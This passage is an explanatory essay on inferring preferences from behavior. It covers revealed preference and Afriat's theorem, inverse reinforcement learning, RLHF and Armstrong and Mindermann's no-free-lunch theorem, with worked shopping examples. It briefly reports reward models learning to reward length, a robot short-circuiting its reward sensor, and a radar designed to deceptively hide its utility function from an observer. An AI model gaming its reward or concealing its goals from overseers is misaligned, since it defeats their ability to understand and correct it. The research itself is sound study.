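# Economic rationalizability and the no-free-lunch theorem for inferring rewards from behavior

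## Inferring what people want from what they do

In economics, a record of choices is rationalizable if, under some ranking of the options, the person chose the best one available each time. Economists have asked since 1938 which records are rationalizable and what such a record reveals about the chooser. AI researchers took up a related problem around 2000, when they began to infer people's goals from demonstrations so that machines could pursue the same goals. Both groups face the difficulty that a person's behavior depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it, but an observer sees only the behavior.

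The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 exactly which finite lists of purchases a shopper could have made if she always bought the best basket she could afford. Other lists contradict that assumption. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann made no assumptions about how people turn goals into actions, and proved that every goal is then consistent with every behavior. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results on what learning and search can achieve without assumptions.

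### Three fields that want preferences

Paul Samuelson began economists' work on revealed preference in 1938. Keita explains in *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics* (2012) that Samuelson wanted to make economics an empirical science by removing unobservable psychological concepts such as utility. He relied on purchases instead. A shopper who buys basket x when she could have had basket y reveals that she prefers x. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state the resulting test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. A shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule in 1950 to rule out longer loops, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In *New developments in revealed preference theory*, Echenique (2019)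 values this work because it gave the hypothesis of rationality an empirical meaning, which allows a record of purchases to refute it.

Besides forecasting purchases, economists want to know whether a reform would leave people better off and what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax. There is therefore almost no past data on how Danes respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel made most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions, though these results depend on the accuracy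 of the estimated preferences.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the corresponding field in AI. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. That works for chess, where a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but it works badly for scrambling an egg, because nobody knows what formula to write. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behavior. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimizing. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every action is as good as any other. They therefore chose the reward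 function that most sharply separates the observed behavior from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but it isn't guaranteed to be the demonstrator's own reward function.

Learning from a demonstrator often doesn't require recovering the demonstrator's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that copying is not enough when the machine has to do better than the human or work in a new environment, or when people have to be able to inspect its goal. Route planning is one example, because a program that merely copied drivers would also copy their detours. Rawat and Rust report that engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters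 to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a machine's output as evidence of what they want. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers first developed the method for goals that are hard to specify. It is now one of several stages in finishing a language model, and it mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to express as a formula.

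Here too, a reward model could predict the raters' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose that tired raters pick the longer of two answers without reading to the end. A reward model that predicts their picks exactly will reward length, and the language model will learn to write needlessly long answers. Lambert lists a bias toward length among the known problems of RLHF, and he calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective. Developers want the answer that would leave people better off, and a rater's pick matters as evidence of which answer that is.

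Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that RLHF rests on revealed preference theory, which comes from economics, and that AI researchers have largely adopted the theory's central assumption without considering alternatives. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in the title, so the count probably overstates how common this is outside that kind of work.

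### Goals, planners and behavior

Maria goes through a canteen line every day and takes either cake or fruit. The cake is next to the till on some days, and the fruit is on others.

Economists describe Maria's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number, higher for options she prefers. It might give cake a 2 and fruit a 1. If Maria always takes what she likes better, only the order of the numbers matters, so 200 and −5 would describe her preferences equally well.

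AI researchers describe what Maria wants with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each *state*, meaning each situation she might be in. Here there are two states (cake by the till, fruit by the till) and two actions, so the reward function has four numbers. If Maria does not care where the food stands, the number for cake is the same in both states, and so is the number for fruit.

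Many choices have later consequences, and then the reward of the moment is not all that counts. The *value* of an action adds the two together:

value of action a in state s = reward of a in s + β × expected value of the state that follows

The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Most of IRL uses this equation, and so does dynamic discrete choice, the econometric study of people who choose repeatedly among a few actions with later consequences. We can ignore later consequences in Maria's choice of snack, so value and reward are equal.

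A *policy* is a full description of behavior: which action Maria takes in each state, or with what probability. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, which often causes confusion between the fields.) A *planner* is the rule that turns her reward function into her policy, including all her biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). If p(R) equals the observed policy π, then p and R form a *compatible pair*. Some compatible pairs, called *degenerate pairs*, fit by construction and give no information about what Maria wants. One example combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that returns her actual policy whatever the reward.

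The simplest planner takes the option with the highest value every time. Real people vary, so both fields mostly work with *logit choice*, in which better options are more likely, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For Maria:

probability of cake = exp(2/σ) / (exp(2/σ) + exp(1/σ))

The number σ sets the amount of noise. At σ = 1 she takes cake on 73 percent of days, at σ = 0.25 on 98 percent, and at σ = 10 on 52 percent, which is close to tossing a coin. AI researchers also call this rule softmax or Boltzmann-rational choice.

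The same formula can be interpreted in two ways. In dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain, Maria makes no mistakes. Her choices only look random because she knows things the observer does not, such as her mood that day. Armstrong and Mindermann, like much of the IRL literature, treat the formula as noisy rationality, in which the planner sometimes falls short of the best action. On the days when Maria takes fruit, she is right to take it under the first interpretation and makes a mistake under the second, but the formula gives the same 27 percent in both cases.

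### Fitting the data and finding the preference

Any attempt to infer goals from behavior is defined by the planners and reward functions the researcher allows and by the data. The main approaches differ in these respects.

| Approach | Allowed planners | Allowed rewards | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Buy the best affordable basket | Any utility function for which a slightly better basket always exists nearby | Prices and purchases |
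| IRL as Ng and Russell posed it | Act optimally | Any reward function, or weighted sums of chosen features | A whole policy, or a set of demonstrations |
| Dynamic discrete choice | Logit choice, in the standard case | Often weighted sums of chosen features | Sequences of states and actions |
| RLHF | Logit choice between two answers (the Bradley–Terry model) | Any score that the reward model can compute | Raters' comparisons |
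| Armstrong and Mindermann | Every function from rewards to policies | Every reward function with values from −1 to 1 | A whole policy |

The model is *testable* if some possible data would fit none of the allowed pairs. Whether the reward can be identified is a separate question. The reward is *identified* if, given the data and the assumptions, every pair that fits has the same reward. If the data and the assumptions only narrow the reward to a set, it is *partially identified*.

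Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the order of the options, and Armstrong and Mindermann rightly treat this ambiguity as harmless. The problem arises when two pairs, each made up of a planner and a reward function, fit the behavior equally well but rank the options differently.

It is easy to build a model that passes the test without determining the preference. Suppose an observer assumes Maria uses one of two planners. One takes whichever item she prefers, and the other takes whichever item is nearest the till, regardless of preference. The observer also assumes that she strictly prefers one item to the other and that this preference doesn't depend on the day or where the food is placed. For twenty days the cake is by the till, and Maria takes it every day.

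If Maria had taken cake on some of those days and fruit on others, the model would have failed, because neither planner could have produced that record. Her actual record fits the model in three ways. She may prefer cake and choose what she prefers, prefer cake and take what is nearest, or prefer fruit and take what is nearest. These explanations are *observationally equivalent*, which means that they predict the same data, even though they differ on whether Maria prefers cake or fruit. Observing her for another thousand days with the cake by the till would not help distinguish them.

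If the canteen moves the fruit to the till and Maria reaches past it for the cake, only one pair of planner and preference still fits, and the observer can conclude that she prefers cake. This conclusion depends on the short list of planners, because adding one that always takes the worse item would make a preference for fruit fit again. If she switches to fruit, the observer can rule out the planner that picks whichever item she prefers. The remaining planner takes the nearest item and fits either preference, so the observer learns how she chooses but not what she wants.

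An observer who relaxes the assumption about Maria's rewards can explain the switch in another way. Perhaps she dislikes reaching and is happiest with whatever is closest, in which case she made no mistake on any day. The difference matters to a canteen manager who wants to serve her well, because a hidden preference for fruit, unlike a dislike of reaching, is a reason to keep the fruit by the till. Maria's behavior is the same under both explanations. To choose between them, the manager needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal, and which observed behavior cannot confirm.

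Identification can also come without testability, which is arguably the more dangerous combination because it produces a precise number. Suppose Maria's choices on days with cake by the till follow a logit model with σ = 1. If she takes cake on any share of those days strictly between 0 and 100 percent, exactly one difference in value fits, the logarithm of the odds, so no such share can contradict the model. A share of 73 percent gives a difference of about 1 in favor of cake. If Maria actually prefers fruit but grabs the nearest item on most days, the estimate fits perfectly but has the wrong sign.

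Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in practical applications. Economists who study repeated choices often get a unique answer by assuming they know the reward of one reference action in every state. If that assumption is false, the model can reproduce behavior exactly but have the wrong rewards, and it can make wrong predictions for a changed environment. They extend this concern to self-driving cars, where a reward function inferred from city traffic may work well in the city but fail on country roads.

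Economists still recover preferences from behavior by making assumptions that go beyond the behavior itself. These assumptions concern how people choose, what they could plausibly want, or how the data came about. Which assumptions make this possible, and do they hold for the data that train AI systems, such as a map service's trip logs or raters' comparisons of two answers?

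## Afriat's theorem: fix the planner and test it

Revealed preference theory fixes the planner and leaves only the shopper's preferences unknown. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), Afriat showed how to test that planner against a list of purchases. The theorem is usually dated to 1967, when the paper appeared in a journal.

The test needs prices and quantities from a finite number of shopping trips. As in Samuelson's work, the shopper reveals that she likes her purchase at least as much as any other bundle she could have afforded. If the other bundle would have cost strictly less, she must like her purchase strictly more, because she could have afforded an improved version of that bundle, with a little more of everything, and turned it down.

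Like Houthakker's rule, the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids loops of such comparisons, but only loops with at least one strict step. A utility maximizer can't break this rule, because her first bundle would then have a higher utility than itself. Afriat showed that, surprisingly, the converse also holds. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as an equivalence: a finite set of prices and purchases fits the maximization of a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. Checking for the forbidden loops therefore tests everything that utility maximization implies about such data.

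### Two shoppers

Two people each go shopping twice for rice and beans, which the shop sells in any quantity. The bundle (1, 4) is 1 kilo of rice and 4 kilos of beans, and prices are listed in the same order.

| Trip | Prices per kilo | Bought | Paid | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper A, first | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |
| Shopper A, second | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 9 |
| Shopper B, first | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
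| Shopper B, second | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |

Shopper A passes the test because on each trip the other bundle would have cost more than she spent, so no loop can form. If x is the amount of rice and y the amount of beans, the utility function √x + √y fits her choices exactly. With a budget of 6, its maximum is at (1, 4) under the first prices and at (4, 1) under the second.

Shopper B fails. On his first trip he paid 9 for (1, 4) when (4, 1) would have cost 6, so he must strictly prefer (1, 4). On his second trip he paid 9 for (4, 1) when (1, 4) would have cost 6, so he must strictly prefer (4, 1). No increasing utility function can represent both preferences.

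Dziewulski and colleagues note that with only two goods, comparing trips in pairs is enough, as Samuelson's weak axiom does. With three goods, longer loops must be checked too. Suppose a shopper buys (1, 0, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3), then (1, 1, 0) at prices (3, 1, 2), then (0, 1, 1) at prices (2, 3, 1). She spends 4 each time. The second bundle would have cost 3 on the first trip, the third would have cost 3 on the second trip, and the first would have cost 3 on the third trip. The remaining bundle cost 5 on every trip, so no two trips contradict each other, but the three together form a loop.

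Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) study consumers like her, who obey the weak axiom without maximizing any utility function. They find that the usual methods for recovering preferences may not be informative enough for these consumers. They instead give each pair of choices its own "local" utility function, which amounts to a different planner, and use this to derive new bounds on the consumer's preferences.

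### From inequalities to a utility function

Afriat's theorem also provides a recipe for a utility function whenever the data pass. Give each trip t two numbers. The first, u_t, is the utility of the bundle she bought. The second, λ_t, is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought her on that trip, and it must be greater than zero. For every pair of trips s and t, the numbers have to satisfy

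u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at trip t's prices − cost of bundle t at trip t's prices)

These *Afriat inequalities* are easiest to understand for a smooth, concave utility function. A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Such a function never rises above a straight-line extrapolation from any of its points. At the bundle she bought, a maximizer gets the same extra utility, λ_t, from the last unit of money spent on each good. The extrapolation from that bundle therefore adds λ_t for each unit of money by which another bundle costs more, and subtracts λ_t for each unit by which it costs less.

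Once an observer has numbers that satisfy the inequalities, the utility function is

U(bundle) = the smallest value, over all trips t, of u_t + λ_t × (cost of the bundle at trip t's prices − amount spent on trip t)

Each trip sets an upper bound on the utility of every bundle, and U is the lowest of these bounds. Any bundle she could have afforded on trip t costs no more than she spent, so its utility is at most u_t. The bundle she bought has utility u_t, because the inequalities keep the other trips' bounds at or above u_t. Her purchase is therefore at least as good as any other bundle she could have afforded.

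For Shopper A, the difference in cost is 3 on both trips. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives U(x, y) = min(2x + y − 6, x + 2y − 6). For Shopper B, the difference is −3, so he would need u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λ's are positive. A computer can run the same check on long records. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains that the check for N trips is a linear program with 2N unknowns and N² constraints, besides the condition on the λ's.

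Shopper B would pass if the λ's could be zero. Equal u's would then satisfy both inequalities, and the utility function would be constant. Like Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere, a constant utility function fits every possible record. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the utility function to be increasing, since without some such condition every shopper would pass.

Afriat's theorem therefore restricts what the shopper may want as well as fixing how she chooses. Dziewulski and colleagues show that a mild restriction is enough, namely that a slightly better bundle always exists nearby. If the data fit any preferences of that kind, they also fit a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function, so no finite list of purchases can refute continuity or concavity.

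### What a pass reveals

Shopper A's purchases fit many utility functions, and these rank her bundles differently. The function √x + √y makes her indifferent between the two bundles she bought. But min(2x + y − 6, x + 2y − 4) also fits, and it gives (4, 1) a utility of 2 and (1, 4) a utility of 0. Swapping the 4 and the 6 in this function reverses the ranking and fits just as well. Even an observer who knows that she maximizes her utility can't tell which of the two bundles she prefers.

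The observer can still rank some other bundles. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand from purchases without assuming a formula for the utility function. *Empirical welfare economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) builds on his work. It shows that for every increasing, concave utility function that fits the data to rank one bundle above another, the better bundle must be a mixture of bundles that the data, together with the assumption that more is better, reveal to be at least as good as the worse one. At least one bundle in the mixture must be revealed to be strictly better.

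Shopper A never bought (2.5, 2.5) or (0, 3), but we can still infer from her purchases which is better for her. The bundle (0, 3) would have cost her 3 on the first trip and 6 on the second, so she likes (1, 4) strictly more than (0, 3) and likes (4, 1) at least as much as (0, 3). The bundle (2.5, 2.5) is an equal mixture of her two purchases, so it must also be better for her than (0, 3), even though it contains fewer beans. A policy that moved her from (0, 3) to (2.5, 2.5) would make her better off under every increasing, concave utility function that fits her purchases. We can't infer from her purchases whether a move from (1, 4) to (4, 1) would make her better or worse off.

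The first of these rankings depends on concavity. A shopper who dislikes having rice and beans in similar amounts could make Shopper A's two purchases and still prefer (0, 3) to (2.5, 2.5). Chambers and Echenique point out that assuming concavity makes no difference when testing whether one person's purchases fit a utility function, since any record that fits one also fits a concave one. But when judging which bundle is better for her, concavity is a substantive assumption about her tastes that her purchases can't test.

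The method extends to groups. Suppose a government wants to know whether a proposed division of goods is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Chambers and Echenique can sometimes show from past purchases that the division is inefficient for all utility functions that fit those purchases. Otherwise, they conclude only that it may be efficient. They also bound the waste, using the smallest fraction of the goods that could make everyone as well off as the proposed division would.

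More trips at other prices would narrow the set of utility functions that fit the choices. Chambers and Echenique cite work by Andreu Mas-Colell on when one can recover preferences precisely from large data sets. One condition is that people face a rich enough range of budgets. These results assume that the planner is right, and passing the test can't establish that. On both trips Shopper A spent 2 on the dearer food and 4 on the cheaper one. Perhaps she learned at home to divide her food money this way and has never considered which bundle she would enjoy most.

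Observing her at other prices would not reveal the habit. Whenever the two prices differ, the habit leads to the same purchases as maximizing the larger of x^(2/3) · y^(1/3) and x^(1/3) · y^(2/3), which is an increasing utility function. She would pass every test, and an economist would infer preferences she may not have. A planner that follows the habit regardless of her preferences is compatible with any utility function, much like the degenerate pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

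### What a failure leaves open

Shopper B's record contains a contradiction, but it doesn't show which purchase, if either, was a mistake. If the observer deletes either trip, the other one passes the test. B may prefer (1, 4) and have made a mistake on the second trip, or prefer (4, 1) and have made a mistake on the first. His tastes may instead have changed between the trips, in which case he made no mistake.

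Both purchases may even have been mistakes. Suppose Shopper B has the utility function √x + √y, which fits Shopper A, and mixes up the two price tags on each trip. He will choose the bundles in the table, expecting to pay 6 but paying 9 at the till. If he had read the tags correctly and planned to spend 9, he would have bought 6 kilos of the cheaper food and 1.5 kilos of the more expensive one. So the two shoppers could have identical preferences and differ only in how well they read prices. An observer could make progress only by knowing something about the size of such errors.

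Economists can measure how serious a failure is. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure based on cost efficiency, roughly the share of the budget the shopper puts to good use. Shopper B's contradiction disappears only if the observer allows him to waste a third of his money. Chambers and Echenique report that empirical studies often find violations, but that these are arguably relatively small in many settings. When a violation is small, utility maximization is a reasonable approximation, but the observer still can't tell where the mistake is.

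Some GARP violations involve no mistake. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods that come only in whole units. In a version with food, a shopper with 3 to spend buys one packet of rice when rice costs 3 and beans cost 2. When the prices are swapped, she buys one packet of beans. She buys the more expensive packet both times, which violates GARP. But if she likes rice and beans equally, she has lost nothing, because the change of 1 from the cheaper packet would not have bought her another. The argument for strict preference depends on her being able to spend the change, so it works again if she can spend it on some divisible good, even one the observer never sees.

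### Radars as shoppers

Vikram Krishnamurthy, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, has brought Afriat's test into IRL with several co-authors. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) considers a drone operator observing an enemy radar. The operator wants to know whether the radar is "cognitive", meaning it adapts its signals to maximize some utility function within its limits. If it is, the operator wants to estimate that function and predict what the radar will do next, possibly to jam it.

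In one version, which Krishnamurthy describes in his 2025 monograph, the radar divides its time between several drones. The share of time it spends on each drone corresponds to the quantity bought. The price is how precisely the radar can already predict that drone's movement, and the operator changes it by maneuvering the drone more or less erratically. The radar's budget limits the sum of price times quantity across the drones. The operator tries different maneuvers, records how the radar reallocates its time, and checks whether the record satisfies the Afriat inequalities.

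If the record passes, the operator recovers a set of utility functions. He can also work out the possible responses to a new maneuver, which are all those that use the whole budget and keep the enlarged record consistent with GARP. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful, because any increasing transformation of it fits equally well. He acknowledges that analysts often want one anyway and suggests several ways to choose it, such as taking a point in the center of the set of solutions, though the center fits the data no better than the other solutions.

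He lists three differences from the classical form of IRL, in which the observer knows the optimal policy and how actions change the state. The revealed preference method first tests whether the agent maximizes anything. It also lets the observer probe the agent instead of just watching, and it handles responses that vary continuously. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* describes revealed preference as the more general framework, and *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) calls IRL a trivial case of it. That is too strong a description of Afriat's own theorem, which treats each purchase as a separate choice from a known budget and has no states or later consequences.

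It is also harder to justify assuming that the budget is known for a radar than for a shopper. A shopper's prices can be read off the shelf, but a radar pays no prices, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues have to derive its budget from assumptions about how it tracks targets and how precise that tracking can be. If they get the budget wrong, a radar that does maximize its utility could fail the test.

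Noise creates a similar ambiguity, because a violation may come from the operator's imperfect measurement of the radar's response or from a radar that doesn't maximize. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no check with a statistical test. They choose the maneuvers to keep one kind of error below a set rate and make the other as rare as possible.

The planner stays fixed throughout. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the working assumption that a cognitive radar is a constrained utility maximizer. The test can reject this assumption for a particular radar, but the method then has no second planner for interpreting the data that failed the test. They also set aside the case of a radar that knows it is being probed and deliberately responds badly to confuse the operator.

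In the monograph, Krishnamurthy designs this kind of deception for the radar. The radar departs slightly from its best responses, so that its record still satisfies the Afriat inequalities, but only barely. He reports numerical examples in which small losses in performance hide the utility function to a significant degree. The record passes the operator's test, although the radar is no longer simply maximizing the utility function the operator wants to find.

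Krishnamurthy also extends the test to several agents whose choices affect one another. He notes that if the agents may be playing any game, the revealed preference conditions may always hold, in which case no record could count against the model. He therefore restricts the test to concave potential games, which some records fail to fit. In these games, a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing her action.

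## Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem: leave the planner free

Unlike Afriat, who fixes the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann allow every planner and ask what an observer can still learn about the reward.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a person acts in a world with a list of states, a finite set of actions and known probabilities for how each action changes the state. Her policy picks a single action for each state. The observer knows this world and the whole policy, including what she would do in states she has never reached, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. He doesn't know the planner p or the reward function R behind the policy, and has to infer both.

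Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem has two halves. First, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Second, for every planner p and every policy π that p can return, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. For the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. The second half restates what it means for p to be able to return π. Behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never have produced the behavior.

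We can count the planners in a small case. Suppose Maria strictly prefers either cake or fruit, wherever the food is placed. She has four possible policies: always cake, always fruit, always the item by the till, or always the other item. A planner assigns one of these policies to each of the two preferences, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Suppose she always takes cake. Four of the 16 planners turn a preference for cake into this policy, and four turn a preference for fruit into it. An observer who thinks all 16 equally likely has therefore learned nothing about which food she prefers. The same is true for the other three policies.

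If he thinks some planners are more likely than others, her behavior can favor one preference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the probability of the policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This cannot be calculated until the observer supplies P(p), a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

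### Three degenerate pairs and the sign flip

From any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs.

One pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner from the proof above, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the *indifferent planner*. If this pair were right, Maria would want nothing and would take cake as a reflex.

The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state. Armstrong and Mindermann pair it with a reward function that encodes the policy π by giving 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Under this pair, Maria wants to do exactly what she does, including any accidental slips.

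The last pair negates both parts of the greedy one. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negated greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The negated reward function gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, so this planner also reproduces π. Under this pair, Maria would be making the worst available choice every day.

A machine that served Maria would behave very differently depending on which of these pairs it used. With a reward of zero, it would have no reason to do anything. With her policy as the reward, it would copy her, including her mistakes. With the negated reward, it would do anything except what she does.

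The same negation works on every compatible pair. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose Maria likes cake, dislikes queues and plans fairly well. A *sign flip* gives an account that fits her behavior equally well, in which she dislikes cake, likes queues and plans so badly that she ends up with the cake and the short queue. The two accounts are equally detailed but lead to opposite recommendations.

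### The cost of a wrong guess

Regret measures how much a machine loses by not knowing the reward. For a reward function R, the regret of a policy is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that observe their own reward through a faulty channel. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower is as good as it seems and the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behavior as the same kind of faulty signal, a distorted version of the behavior that would be best for the person.

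The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Whatever the machine does, its total reward under −R is minus its total under R. Let M be the highest total that any policy could reach under R, m the lowest, and V the total that the machine's policy reaches. Then

regret under R = M − V

regret under −R = V − m

The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. For the R with the widest gap, M − m is the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function, so every policy's regret could be at least half of that maximum.

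Suppose a canteen manager has to pick Maria's snack each day without knowing whether cake is worth 1 to her and fruit −1, or the reverse. If he always serves cake, he loses either nothing or 2 a day compared with the best choice. If he alternates, he loses 1 a day on average in both cases, and no other plan has a smaller worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar theorem for robust optimization, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a set of possible reward functions. If the set is rich enough, even that policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the attainable value.

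The bound concerns the worst case among all reward functions, including one that rewards going hungry, and it doesn't measure how likely a large loss is. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because allowing every fault leaves effectively no connection between the observed and the true reward. They conclude that researchers should state precisely how the two are related. They assume, among other things, that the sensor is reliable in certain states and wrong in at most a fixed number of others, and show that two natural designs for a learning agent can still suffer nearly the maximum regret.

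### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Scientists also face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Researchers generally escape no-free-lunch theorems the same way, by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely. One might hope this would help with Maria, since "she likes cake and takes what she likes" sounds simpler than a story about reflexes or perverse planning.

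Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A very short program can print a million digits that repeat 01, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be long, because it has to list them.

Their argument starts from the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person's policy. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for this pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that into a program for a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, these are "return this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, they are "give 1 to the action this policy takes and 0 to the rest" and a loop that searches for the highest reward. Negating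 both parts takes another line or two. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the policy is.

How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, nor the sign flip, ever lengthens the shortest program by more than c. They then prove two results for any such language:

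- **Proposition 7.** All three degenerate pairs are within c of the lowest complexity that any compatible pair can have.
- **Proposition 8.** The complexity of any compatible pair differs by at most c from that of its sign-flipped version. Flipping twice restores the original pair, so neither version can be much longer than the other.

If the simplest compatible pair took a billion bits to write down and c were a thousand, each degenerate pair would take at most a thousand bits more. A more detailed record of behavior would not raise this limit, because c is the same for every policy.

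Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative, but their Proposition 8 only shows that the two are close in complexity. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so if negation adds ten bits, the negative is about a thousand times less likely. But that difference would come from how negation is encoded in the description language, not from the person's behavior.

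Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting running time as well as length would penalize the greedy planner, which has to run the policy again for every action it considers, but not the indifferent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy pairs can avoid this penalty if planners may read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would still allow the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's would still allow the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, would exclude the three standard pairs, but it would not rule out using the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner in the other half.

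### The unproved step

Proposition 7 leaves open the possibility that the right pair is the simplest of all, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex. A strict preference for simplicity would then still pick the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need Conjecture 9, that a reasonable pair, meaning one compatible with human judgments about what is rational, is not close to the minimum complexity. They argue for the conjecture but don't claim to prove it.

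Armstrong and Mindermann first point out that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their Social Security numbers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reasonable pair must specify how strong anchoring is in every situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too, and the conjecture is about the difference in complexity between the two. If people's actions come from something like goals and planning, the shortest program for their behavior might use that pair to generate it.

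Their next argument addresses the difference. Even someone who knows the whole policy has to make many more judgments to say which actions were mistakes, and people make these judgments differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the judgments vary this much, a pair that matches one particular set of them must contain information that the policy lacks. This is the best argument for the conjecture, but one of the reasonable pairs could still be an especially short way to generate the behavior.

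Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has found a simple method for inferring goals and biases from behavior, although philosophers have discussed human rationality for thousands of years. They call this indicative but not a proof.

The argument also has a counterpart in physics, but physicists usually have a test that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. One could describe the history of the universe by natural laws and a starting state, or by a degenerate "law" that lists everything that happens. Physicists prefer simple laws and do well with them, so the argument may seem to prove too much. But they can usually test rival laws by running an experiment for which the laws predict different results. The observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so no further observation of her behavior can narrow down the planner-reward pairs that remain.

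Another weakness of the simplicity result is that it depends on the choice of language. It is false in a language designed so that the right pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair has an enormously long one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and also that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their own test is whether c feels low enough. But an observer who wants to learn the reward from behavior alone couldn't design such a language, because he would already need to know the right pair.

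### What Afriat's assumptions exclude

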